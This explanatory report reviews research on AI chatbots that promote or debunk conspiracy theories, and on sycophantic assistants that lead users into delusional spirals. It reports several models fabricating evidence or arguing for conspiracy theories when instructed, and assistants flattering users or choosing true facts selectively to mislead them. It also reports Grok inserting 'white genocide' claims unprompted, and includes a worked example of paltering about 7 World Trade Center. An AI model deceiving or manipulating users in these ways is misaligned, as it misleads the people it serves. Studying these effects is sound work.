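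A truth constraint also depends on whoever writes the prompt. A company that wants an accurate assistant can add it in one sentence, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out. In the experiment, the model could tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction, so a developer could try to build the same behaviour into the model.

### Misleading people with true statements

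Belief still rose under the truth constraint, although only about 6 per cent of the claims promoting the conspiracy theory were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means choosing or arranging true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion.

An assistant could use only true statements to argue that explosives brought down 7 World Trade Center, a 47-storey office building, on 11 September 2001. It could tell a user that no plane hit the building, that no other tall building had ever collapsed mainly because of fire, and that the BBC announced the collapse about 20 minutes before it happened. Together, these statements suggest that somebody planned the collapse and told the press too soon. The assistant would have left out that debris from the north tower set the building alight, that the fires burned for almost seven hours, that firefighters had cleared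 the area because they expected the building to fall, and that the BBC had repeated a mistaken news agency report.

A fact-checker who went through the assistant's three claims one at a time would mark every one as true. The error is in what the user infers from them. A fact supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

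odds after = odds before × (chance of the fact if there was a plot ÷ chance of the fact if there was not).

Suppose a user is 50 per cent confident in the plot and thinks an early announcement is ten times as likely if there was a plot as if there wasn't. The announcement moves their odds from even to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. If they knew that firefighters had been expecting the collapse for hours, they might think an early announcement about equally likely either way and stay at 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how missing context can change the conclusion even though the announcement did happen.

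The conversations fit this explanation. In the quarter of conversations where the assistant promoted a conspiracy theory with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Accuracy was not randomly assigned within each experiment, so the most accurate conversations may have been about the more plausible theories. Even so, the assistant did not need many falsehoods to raise belief.

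A summary can include every relevant fact and still be slanted, so a fact-checker who also looked for omissions could miss the slant. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models 160 invented scenarios in which someone had to make a decision, for example about a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. The models summarised each set of six facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to invest.

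The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, and it did not change the balance of favourable and unfavourable facts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It did lead to more favourable wording, such as calling a maximum cost "just $8,900". On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more favourable wording, the goal raised the score by 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.30 for the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 when it reasoned before answering. DeepSeek v4 also became about 17 percentage points more likely to put a favourable fact before an unfavourable one.

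These models are newer than the ones in the promotion experiments, so selective truth is not limited to GPT-4o. The prompts also never told the models to slant anything. But the scenarios did not involve conspiracy theories, and the scores rate only the text, so they do not show how much a change in wording or order would alter readers' beliefs.

Users can be wary of the selective use of true claims even if they cannot detect it in a given reply. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version also told people which side the model they were using was on. Such a warning gives people a reason to ask what the assistant has left out. The consent form in the promotion experiments mentioned only possible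 inaccuracy, but belief still rose.

### Differences between models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, replaced GPT-4o with four models released between July 2025 and February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google upgraded its model to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment. All four models had their normal safeguards, and the prompts again allowed them to invent evidence.

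| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When prompted to argue for a user's conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for their theory became less confident in it.

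The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote more, with the four models averaging about 2,600 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o. When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was better at debunking than promoting, while Claude was somewhat better at promoting. Apart from GPT-5.2, the models were not consistently better at one than the other.

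Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet the conversations in which it promoted a conspiracy theory had the largest average effect. The confidence intervals for Claude and Grok overlap considerably, so the order of those two could be due to chance. Still, a model's share of false claims is a poor guide to how much it can mislead people.

A company's next model may also behave differently. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade when told to, but did not measure the effect on real people. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 per cent of the time when the subject was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control over AI, whereas earlier models had almost never refused. Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, complied in 97 per cent of the promoting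 conversations in the fourth experiment. The two tests used different prompts, so this does not prove that Claude's safeguards became weaker, but it does show that a refusal in one test may not carry over to another.

Google's models varied even more. On plainly harmful subjects such as violent crime, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in 35 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in nearly all of them. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason at length before answering, its rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on those subjects at either setting.

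GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can debunk conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them. Other OpenAI models may not do the same, and other companies' later models could do better or worse than the ones in the table.

### Who changed their minds

Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments to find whose beliefs were easiest to change. For each kind of person, they estimated how much belief would differ after a conversation promoting the conspiracy theory compared with one debunking it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter.

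People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI moved less (4.2 points), perhaps because they had seen assistants make mistakes, although they also differ from other people in many ways. Education made a small difference, and political views made no reliable difference.

The gap also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job" and 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, the American military base that many people associate with aliens. Belief in the September 11 theory may have changed so much because the theory involves many physical details that an assistant can either exploit or explain.

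### What people would post

False beliefs do more harm when people spread them, so in the fourth experiment participants also wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it. They rated how likely they would be to share each post publicly, and the researchers counted a rating above 50 out of 100 as willingness to share. Five language models scored whether each post argued for or against the theory, and the direction of their combined score matched a human coder's judgement 87 per cent of the time.

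Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion was much less effective. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after people talked to Claude and by 8.5 points after they talked to Grok, but neither rise was quite statistically significant. The change was smaller with Gemini, and with GPT-5.2 the share fell by 20.8 points.

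Across all conversations, debunking changed posting 28 times as much as promotion did, but that figure includes many conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote anything. When the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posting about 3 times as much. This comparison is fairer because people's private beliefs moved by similar amounts in both directions in those conversations.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share in public than about what they believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Someone who has just heard good arguments on both sides of the Kennedy assassination might privately lean towards believing there was a plot but not want to defend that view at work. Debunking reduced people's willingness to share conspiracy theories even when it did not change what they believed, which fits this explanation.

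However, the posts were hypothetical, and participants may have guessed that researchers would disapprove of spreading conspiracy theories. The researchers reply that such guesses would also have weakened the effect on belief. That isn't certain, because a participant might be willing to report a belief but hesitate to say they would share it. Much of the conspiracy content online may also come from a small number of committed people, whom these experiments excluded.

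### Following instructions and acting unprompted

In all four experiments, the assistant argued for a conspiracy theory because a researcher had told it to, so the results do not show that an assistant will argue for a second gunman when an ordinary user asks about the Kennedy assassination.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and so a side to take, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, the prompt told it not to deceive anyone. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful.

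Participants in the laboratory had all agreed to discuss the theory, but in ordinary use an assistant with such instructions can follow them only if the subject fits the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant that 3,160 American voters could talk to about whatever they liked. The voters first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

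These hidden instructions shifted opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation in which a chatbot argued against the participant's view shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden persuasion had few chances to work, since the altered assistant never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the people who used it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations.

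A dishonest assistant might have more opportunities to promote a conspiracy theory to users who ask about one, since they have already raised the subject and the conversation could resemble those in the laboratory. Most people never ask, and an assistant that brought up plots unprompted would be easy to notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode soon became public.

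An assistant can also mislead people without being told to. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which seven models affirmed a falsehood in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their replies when the user kept repeating it. Training can contribute to this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that models made true but misleading statements more often after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model with that tendency can promote a conspiracy theory without instruction by siding with the user's own suspicion.

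## A mathematical model of a user and an agreeable assistant

A single agreeable reply can make a user slightly more confident in a suspicion and so more likely to voice it again, which prompts more agreement. If this continues, the user can enter a delusional spiral, in which their confidence in a false belief grows over repeated exchanges. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this loop to find out whether it could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

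### One round of conversation

The user in the model is unsure about one yes-or-no fact. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe, but it could equally be whether a plot was behind a shooting. Suppose that there was no plot. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to their belief in it. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of a plot suggests one in 70 per cent of rounds.
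2. The assistant looks up two items of evidence, such as two news reports.
3. The assistant mentions one item to the user.
4. The user adjusts their belief by Bayes' rule.

Each item has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it. An item that points to a plot is therefore 1.5 times as likely if there was a plot as if there wasn't (60 ÷ 40).

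In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a belief of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and 80 per cent means 4 to 1. Each item for the plot multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each item against it divides them by 1.5, so

odds after = odds before × 1.5^(items for − items against).

A user who starts at 50 per cent and sees 12 more items for the plot than against it reaches odds of about 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent confidence. To pass 99 per cent, a user who starts at 80 per cent needs to see only eight more items for the plot than against it, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs to see 17 more.

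Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes at least 99 per cent confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The threshold represents the point where someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

### How agreement reverses the drift

An impartial assistant mentions one of its two items at random. A sycophantic one mentions whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic, so an assistant with π = 0.3 is sycophantic in about 30 per cent of rounds and impartial in the rest. The assistant is not designed to convince anyone of a plot, and it would support the opposite view just as readily.

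The model includes two kinds of sycophant. A fabricating sycophant can misreport what an item shows. A truthful sycophant must report an item accurately, but it can choose which one. When the user suggests a plot, the truthful sycophant reports an item that favours the plot unless both items point the other way. Both do so in 36 per cent of such rounds (0.6 × 0.6), which leaves 64 per cent in which it supports the plot with a true item.

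| Assistant | Chance of an item for the plot when the user suggests a plot | Chance when the user doubts the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Truthful sycophant | 64% | 16% |
| Fabricating sycophant | 100% | 0% |

Over 100 rounds, an impartial assistant would supply about 40 items for the plot and 60 against. The difference of 20 puts the odds against a plot at more than 3,000 to 1. If the user suggested a plot every time, a truthful sycophant would supply about 64 items for it and 36 against. The user would then become nearly certain of a plot that does not exist, even though everything the assistant said was true.

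A user who is unsure sometimes voices one view and sometimes the other. At 50 per cent confidence in the plot, a truthful sycophant supplies evidence for it in 40 per cent of rounds on average (the average of 64 and 16), the same as an impartial assistant. The user tends to drift towards the plot only after a chance run of evidence for it has raised their confidence above about 71 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the sycophant leads the user to the truth faster than an impartial assistant would.

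These figures assume that every reply is sycophantic. When only some are, the drift can reverse only if π is above about 42 per cent for the truthful assistant or 17 per cent for the fabricating one. At lower rates, the evidence still favours the truth on average, even for a user who suggests a plot every time, but it favours it more weakly. A user who has had a run of misleading evidence therefore takes longer to recover and is more likely to reach 99 per cent first.

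### Naive users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Every user began at 50 per cent. A "naive" user reasons perfectly except for assuming that the assistant is impartial.

With an impartial assistant, catastrophic spirals were very rare. The model's numbers imply that only about 0.8 per cent of users, or (0.4 ÷ 0.6)^12, would ever reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, even in a conversation without a time limit. With a fabricating sycophant, spirals were already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they happened in half of the conversations. Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found similar rates of 44.5 per cent at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1.

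At π = 1, the fabricating assistant's replies contain no information about the world, so users are as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion the user voices first, which strongly influences it but does not determine it, because the user may voice the other view in the next round. Under the model's probabilities, a user who first suggests a plot ends up certain of it about three-quarters of the time.

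False information alone could cause some of these spirals, so the researchers simulated an assistant that makes things up at random, regardless of what the user thinks. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every value of π above zero, because its errors are as likely to push a user back as further. At π = 1, it misled about 23 per cent of simulated naive users within 100 rounds, less than half the rate for a fabricating sycophant.

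Requiring the assistant to be truthful made the spirals less common but did not eliminate them, and they remained significantly more common than the baseline even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, the probabilities in the table imply that about 15 per cent of naive users would eventually become nearly certain of the falsehood, compared with 50 per cent for the fabricating sycophant. Selective truth also raised belief in the human experiments with promoting assistants, but those assistants were instructed to argue for the plot. In the model, selective truth can raise belief even when the assistant has no such goal.

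### Informed users

An "informed" user knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revise their beliefs about both the plot and the assistant after each reply. If the assistant seems to support whatever they say, they give its evidence less weight.

Informed users spiralled far less often than naive ones. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the paper's charts of spiral rates run to 60 per cent for naive users and 1.5 per cent for informed ones. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users spiralled at any value of π. In the original simulations, however, a fabricating sycophant still caused significantly more spirals among informed users than an impartial assistant did when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, informed users noticed the flattery quickly and spirals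 became less common.

Among informed users, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the fabricating one, and significantly more than an impartial assistant at every rate from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces, and the numbers in the model support this. If there really were a plot, an honest assistant would supply evidence for it 60 per cent of the time. A truthful sycophant talking to someone who keeps suggesting a false plot does so 64 per cent of the time, which is very hard to tell apart from 60. A fabricating sycophant does so every time, which soon looks suspicious.

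A user who knows the assistant's strategy can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses how to present evidence wins more convictions, even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge cannot ignore the evidence, because some of it is informative.

When the assistant is highly sycophantic, informed users learn to disregard it and their confidence stays near 50 per cent, so they avoid believing the falsehood but also fail to learn the truth.

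Konigsberg extended the model so that the user then talks to a friend for ten rounds. When the assistant was a fabricating sycophant with π = 1, the friend's average belief in the truth ended lower than with an impartial assistant, by 11.4 points if the user was naive and 9.8 points if the user was informed. Konigsberg argues that informed users pass on a bias that goes unnoticed because it sounds moderate. But the friend in the model trusts everyone equally and could not have noticed a stronger bias either. A simpler explanation is that informed users have learned nothing to pass on, while naive users split between certainty of the truth and certainty of the falsehood, which has about the same effect on the friend's average belief. The informed user's friend mostly fails to learn the truth, but does not become convinced of the falsehood.

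### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Most of the results in Chandra's simulations depend on the chosen numbers. Batista and Griffiths (2026) derived a more general result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their sycophantic assistant supplies the kind of evidence the user would typically see if the user's view were right, rather than picking the most flattering item.

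Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the chance of seeing an item of evidence d if h is true. The user voices a hypothesis h* with probability p(h*), and the assistant then draws an item from p(d|h*). Averaged over everything the user might say, the chance that a particular item d appears is

Σ p(d|h*) p(h*), summed over every hypothesis h*.

The user thinks the item comes from the world and applies Bayes' rule, so their new belief in h is

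p(d|h) p(h) ÷ Σ p(d|h′) p(h′), summed over every hypothesis h′.

The average new belief is the chance of each item times the belief it would produce, added up over all possible items. The sum that gives an item's chance is also the denominator of the new belief, so the two cancel and leave p(d|h) p(h) for each item. Adding this up over all possible items gives p(h), the belief the user started with, so the conversation does not change the user's belief on average.

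The numbers from the first model can illustrate this. Suppose a user is 60 per cent confident of a plot. The assistant supplies an item for the plot with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Such an item raises the user's confidence to 69.2 per cent, and an item against the plot lowers it to 50 per cent. The average is

0.52 × 69.2 + 0.48 × 50 ≈ 60 per cent.

But each item moves an individual user away from 60 per cent in one direction or the other, and someone who has moved towards a plot is more likely to voice it and get more evidence for it. Whether or not the plot was real, about 60 of 100 such users would eventually become almost certain of it and about 40 almost certain that there was none. A researcher who measured only the group's average belief would see no change.

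An impartial assistant instead draws evidence from the world. The hypothesis that best predicts this evidence becomes more likely relative to the others with each round, so the user gets closer to the truth if it is among the hypotheses they are considering. Batista and Griffiths also tested their account in an experiment where people had to guess a rule behind sets of numbers.

In the derivation, the user's only mistake is about where the evidence comes from. The user doesn't have to be biased or want a particular answer. The result holds even if the assistant says nothing false, as long as it can find evidence that fits the user's hypothesis.

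### How sycophantic assistants are

The danger the model implies depends on a realistic value for π, which Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate at 50 to 70 per cent, citing the SycEval benchmark. At those rates, even a truthful sycophant could reverse the direction in which a user's belief drifts.

That estimate is probably too high. SycEval tests whether a model changes its answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Batista and Griffiths report that it found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, but that the model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. In the remaining 43.5 per cent, it changed a wrong answer to a right one, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls "not clearly an error".

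If π were 14.7 per cent, it would be just below the 17 per cent at which a fabricating sycophant can reverse the drift towards the truth. Spirals would still be more common than with an impartial assistant, but on average the evidence would lead users back towards the truth. Neither figure measures π directly, because a model that gives in to a user who is right might also give in to one who is wrong. The rate may also differ by subject. In the 2024 audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, chatbots usually countered conspiracy theories even when the question assumed they were true.

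The rate π may also change during a conversation. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) cites a model by Gallacher in which the user and the assistant's sycophancy affect each other. If satisfied users make an assistant more agreeable, π could be low in the first few replies but high after a hundred.

### Where the assumptions matter

The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result, because Chandra and colleagues ran simulations with numbers they describe as arbitrary but plausible. They report that the pattern does not depend strongly on those numbers. However, the rates of spiralling do, and some of the model's other assumptions could change the pattern.

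The model assumes that the user has no other source of information. Suppose instead that a user who keeps suggesting a plot also sees one impartial news item per round. On average, a fully sycophantic but truthful assistant supplies 0.28 more items for the plot than against it per round (0.64 − 0.36), and the news supplies 0.2 more items against it than for it. The user still drifts towards the plot, but much more slowly. With two news items per round, the user drifts towards the truth instead. If the sycophantic assistant fabricates items, reversing the drift would take more than five news items per round.

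*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which belief changes continuously. Users drift back towards their usual outlook, but the assistant's agreement and the user's liking for flattery push them away from it. Above a certain strength, this feedback creates two stable states, one of them delusional, and a user in the delusional state tends to stay there. Strong, genuine outside evidence can still move them out of it, unless the assistant picks its sources to suit the user.

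Other people can provide such evidence. In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), *Teacher Knows It Best*, a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth lead a whole simulated network to abandon a false belief. The result is encouraging, but it follows partly from the model's assumption that teachers move steadily towards the truth and ignore what everyone around them thinks. Someone who talks mainly to fellow believers may not know anyone like that.

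The model also assumes that the user knows how strong each piece of evidence is. If someone believes that each item is three times as likely under a plot, when it is only 1.5 times as likely, seeing five more items for the plot than against it raises their confidence in the plot from 50 per cent to over 99 per cent. About 13 per cent of such users would eventually become that confident even with an impartial assistant, compared with 0.8 per cent of users who judge the evidence correctly.

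People can also disagree about which way the evidence points. *Change My View?* (2026) describes work by Freeborn in which perfectly rational people with different background beliefs shift their views in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. An official denial might reassure someone who trusts the police and alarm someone who suspects them of taking part. An assistant that supplied impartial evidence would not necessarily bring these two people closer to agreement.

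The users in Chandra's model also treat every item as independent. But twelve articles about a second gunman might all repeat the same witness. Together they justify odds of only 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent confidence, but a user who counts them separately arrives at 99.2 per cent. Counting the same evidence repeatedly would make spirals more likely than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model's assistant can find two new items in every round, while a truthful assistant eventually runs out of new facts about a real event. If it then repeated old ones, a user who recognised the repetition would stop becoming surer.

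The restriction to a yes-or-no fact matters most for single-cause explanations. Such a fact can represent whether there was a plot, but not the several causes of an event such as the Butler shooting. Batista and Griffiths's derivation allows any number of hypotheses, so it can cover this case. Suppose a user thinks the unguarded roof explains everything and keeps asking about it. A sycophantic assistant could reply each time with another accurate fact about the roof. If the user believes these facts are an impartial sample, they will reasonably conclude that there was not much else to find. They would become more certain of a single cause even though the assistant never mentioned a plot or said anything false.

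### From ideal reasoners to people

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people can resist a sycophantic assistant. They argue that if perfect reasoning does not prevent spirals, we should not be surprised when ordinary people fall into them, nor should we blame those people for lazy thinking.

The second part of this argument is sound, because the simulations show that a spiral does not require wishful thinking, a need for closure or a mental illness. But the "upper bound" does not hold for everyone. The naive user does the arithmetic perfectly but is certain that the assistant is impartial, and cannot change their mind about this even after it has agreed with them 100 times. A real person might become suspicious, or get bored and leave. Someone who gives each item half its proper weight would also be harder to mislead, though slower to learn the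 truth. They would need 23 more items for the plot than against it, instead of 12, to reach 99 per cent confidence.

People seem to resemble the ideal reasoner in some ways. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model best described how people judge an adviser's motives and decide how far to follow the advice. It also cites work showing that listeners are less wary when a speaker anticipates and exploits the inferences they will draw.

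*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a rough human counterpart of the model's informed user. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with an assistant instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong. An informed user in the model would have given the assistant's replies less weight. Participants who saw the banner trusted the assistant a little less (d = −0.18 for its moral trustworthiness), but the warning did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right (d = −0.08, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03).

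The interval includes effects slightly larger than 0.15, the smallest effect that Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance would matter, so the warning may have helped a bit. Flattery about a quarrel also differs from agreement with a conspiracy theory, because it concerns the user's own conduct and there may be no fact to check. Even so, the result suggests that people who have read a warning correct for flattery less well than the model's informed user does. They may know that an assistant flatters them without working out how much less to believe it.

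There is also some evidence of the feedback loop itself. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared two statistical models of chat records that contained delusions. The model in which user and assistant influenced each other fitted much better than the one that left out the assistant's influence on the user. However, a better fit does not prove causation, and we cannot tell how often spirals occur from records chosen because they contain delusions.

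Chandra and colleagues cite a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. Rare spirals could harm many people, but multiplying the simulated rates by the number of users would not give a meaningful estimate of how many. Most users do not start out thinking a false claim is 50 per cent likely to be true and then discuss it for 100 rounds with no other source of information.

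## Experiments with agreeable assistants

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues and the derivation by Batista and Griffiths predict that an assistant can make people surer of a belief merely by agreeing with it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this on people, mostly by instructing an assistant to support whatever the participant already thought. Unlike a promoting assistant, which argues for a fixed position, this assistant would support gun control with one participant and gun rights with the next.

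### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an assistant instructed to affirm their view, another with an assistant instructed to question it, and a third with GPT-4o without any such instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

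The researchers measured how certain people were and how extreme their attitudes were, meaning how far their views were from neutral. If supporters and opponents of gun control both move further from neutral, extremity rises even though the group's average opinion may stay the same. Batista and Griffiths's derivation predicts this pattern.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to an agreeable assistant raised the extremity of people's political views by 2.68 points and their certainty by 4.04 points. An assistant that challenged them lowered extremity by an average of 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty. These changes are small, though each came from one brief conversation.

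GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. The effect of agreement therefore seems to have depended on the instruction to agree, at least for this model.

The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, tested whether praise or information was responsible. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The agreeable and challenging assistants each had two versions, one that gave facts and one that only validated or disagreed. When the assistants gave facts, people ended up more extreme after talking to the agreeable one than after talking to the challenging one. When they gave none, there was no difference in extremity. Validation determined how much people enjoyed the conversation. For example, an assistant that gave supporters of gun control only the statistics on their side might change their views, whereas one that only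 told them how sensible they were would be pleasant to talk to but would hardly change their views.

Costello and colleagues found something similar in debunking conversations, where an assistant that could not use evidence barely lowered belief in conspiracy theories. However, the comparison in Rathje's third experiment cannot show whether favourable facts made people's views more extreme, unfavourable facts made them less extreme, or both.

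Participants considered the agreeable assistant unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. Someone confident that gun control saves lives will think an assistant that agrees is accurate and one that raises objections has an agenda. This person is like the naive user in Chandra's model, who mistakes a sycophant's evidence for an impartial sample. In the promotion experiments, by contrast, participants rated the promoting and debunking assistants as about equally unbiased. They had chosen theories they were unsure about, so neither assistant contradicted a firm opinion.

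### A rule behind three numbers

Gun control has no agreed right answer, so a more extreme opinion about it is not necessarily less accurate. Batista and Griffiths used a task with a right answer. They told 557 people that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers and gave them 2-4-6 as an example. Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2".

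The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the assistant.

| Version | Instruction about the examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Use sets of even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Contradict the guess (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | None, but praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
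| Confirming | Fit the guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% |
| Default | None | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default assistant. Examples chosen to contradict a person's guess were less helpful than random ones, perhaps because they could suggest another wrong rule. For instance, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "goes up in equal steps".

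Confidence moved in the opposite direction from success. It rose by 5.4 points with the default assistant and 9.5 points with the confirming one, though more than 90 per cent of each group were wrong at the end. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 points in the random group. The random group's drop was mostly justified, because 70 per cent of them also failed to find the rule but had at least learned that their first guess was wrong.

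Dropout could explain some of the difference. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. If the people who left were the ones confused by the numbers, the success rate among those who remained would be too high. But even if 16 per cent of the random group left and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would be about 25 per cent, still four times the default assistant's. Dropout is a bigger problem for the confidence figures, because nobody knows how sure the missing people were.

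The comparison between the default and random versions was exploratory, although a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p < .001). In one of the planned comparisons, the confirming version did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one (p = .143).

Praise by itself seems to have done little harm, since the agreeable version did no worse than the default. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence mattered more than the friendly tone. The default model apparently chose confirming examples without being told to. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help with a guess as a request to verify it, or that training may have taught it to agree because agreement earns higher ratings.

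The wrong guess in this task is a narrower version of the truth, because every set that increases by 2 from an even number is also a set of even numbers. Someone who tests the guess only with examples that fit it will never meet a contradiction. A person who blames the Butler shooting on a single cause, the unguarded roof, is in a similar position, because the roof did contribute. A false theory about a plot, however, is not part of the truth, so an assistant that looked for real evidence of it would sometimes find evidence against it.

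Participants in the number game could learn only from the assistant's examples and had no reason to care what the rule was. Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether the same thing happens with deep-seated political or social beliefs.

### Agreement compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels with a friend, where people do care who was right. They published a longer version of the study in *Science* in March 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. They also compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often.

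In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI assistant. Those who talked to a sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, the effect on people's judgement was about the same whether they thought the advice came from a person or a machine.

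The other assistant in these experiments disapproved of what the participant had done, so some of the one-point gap may come from criticism lowering people's conviction rather than agreement raising it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

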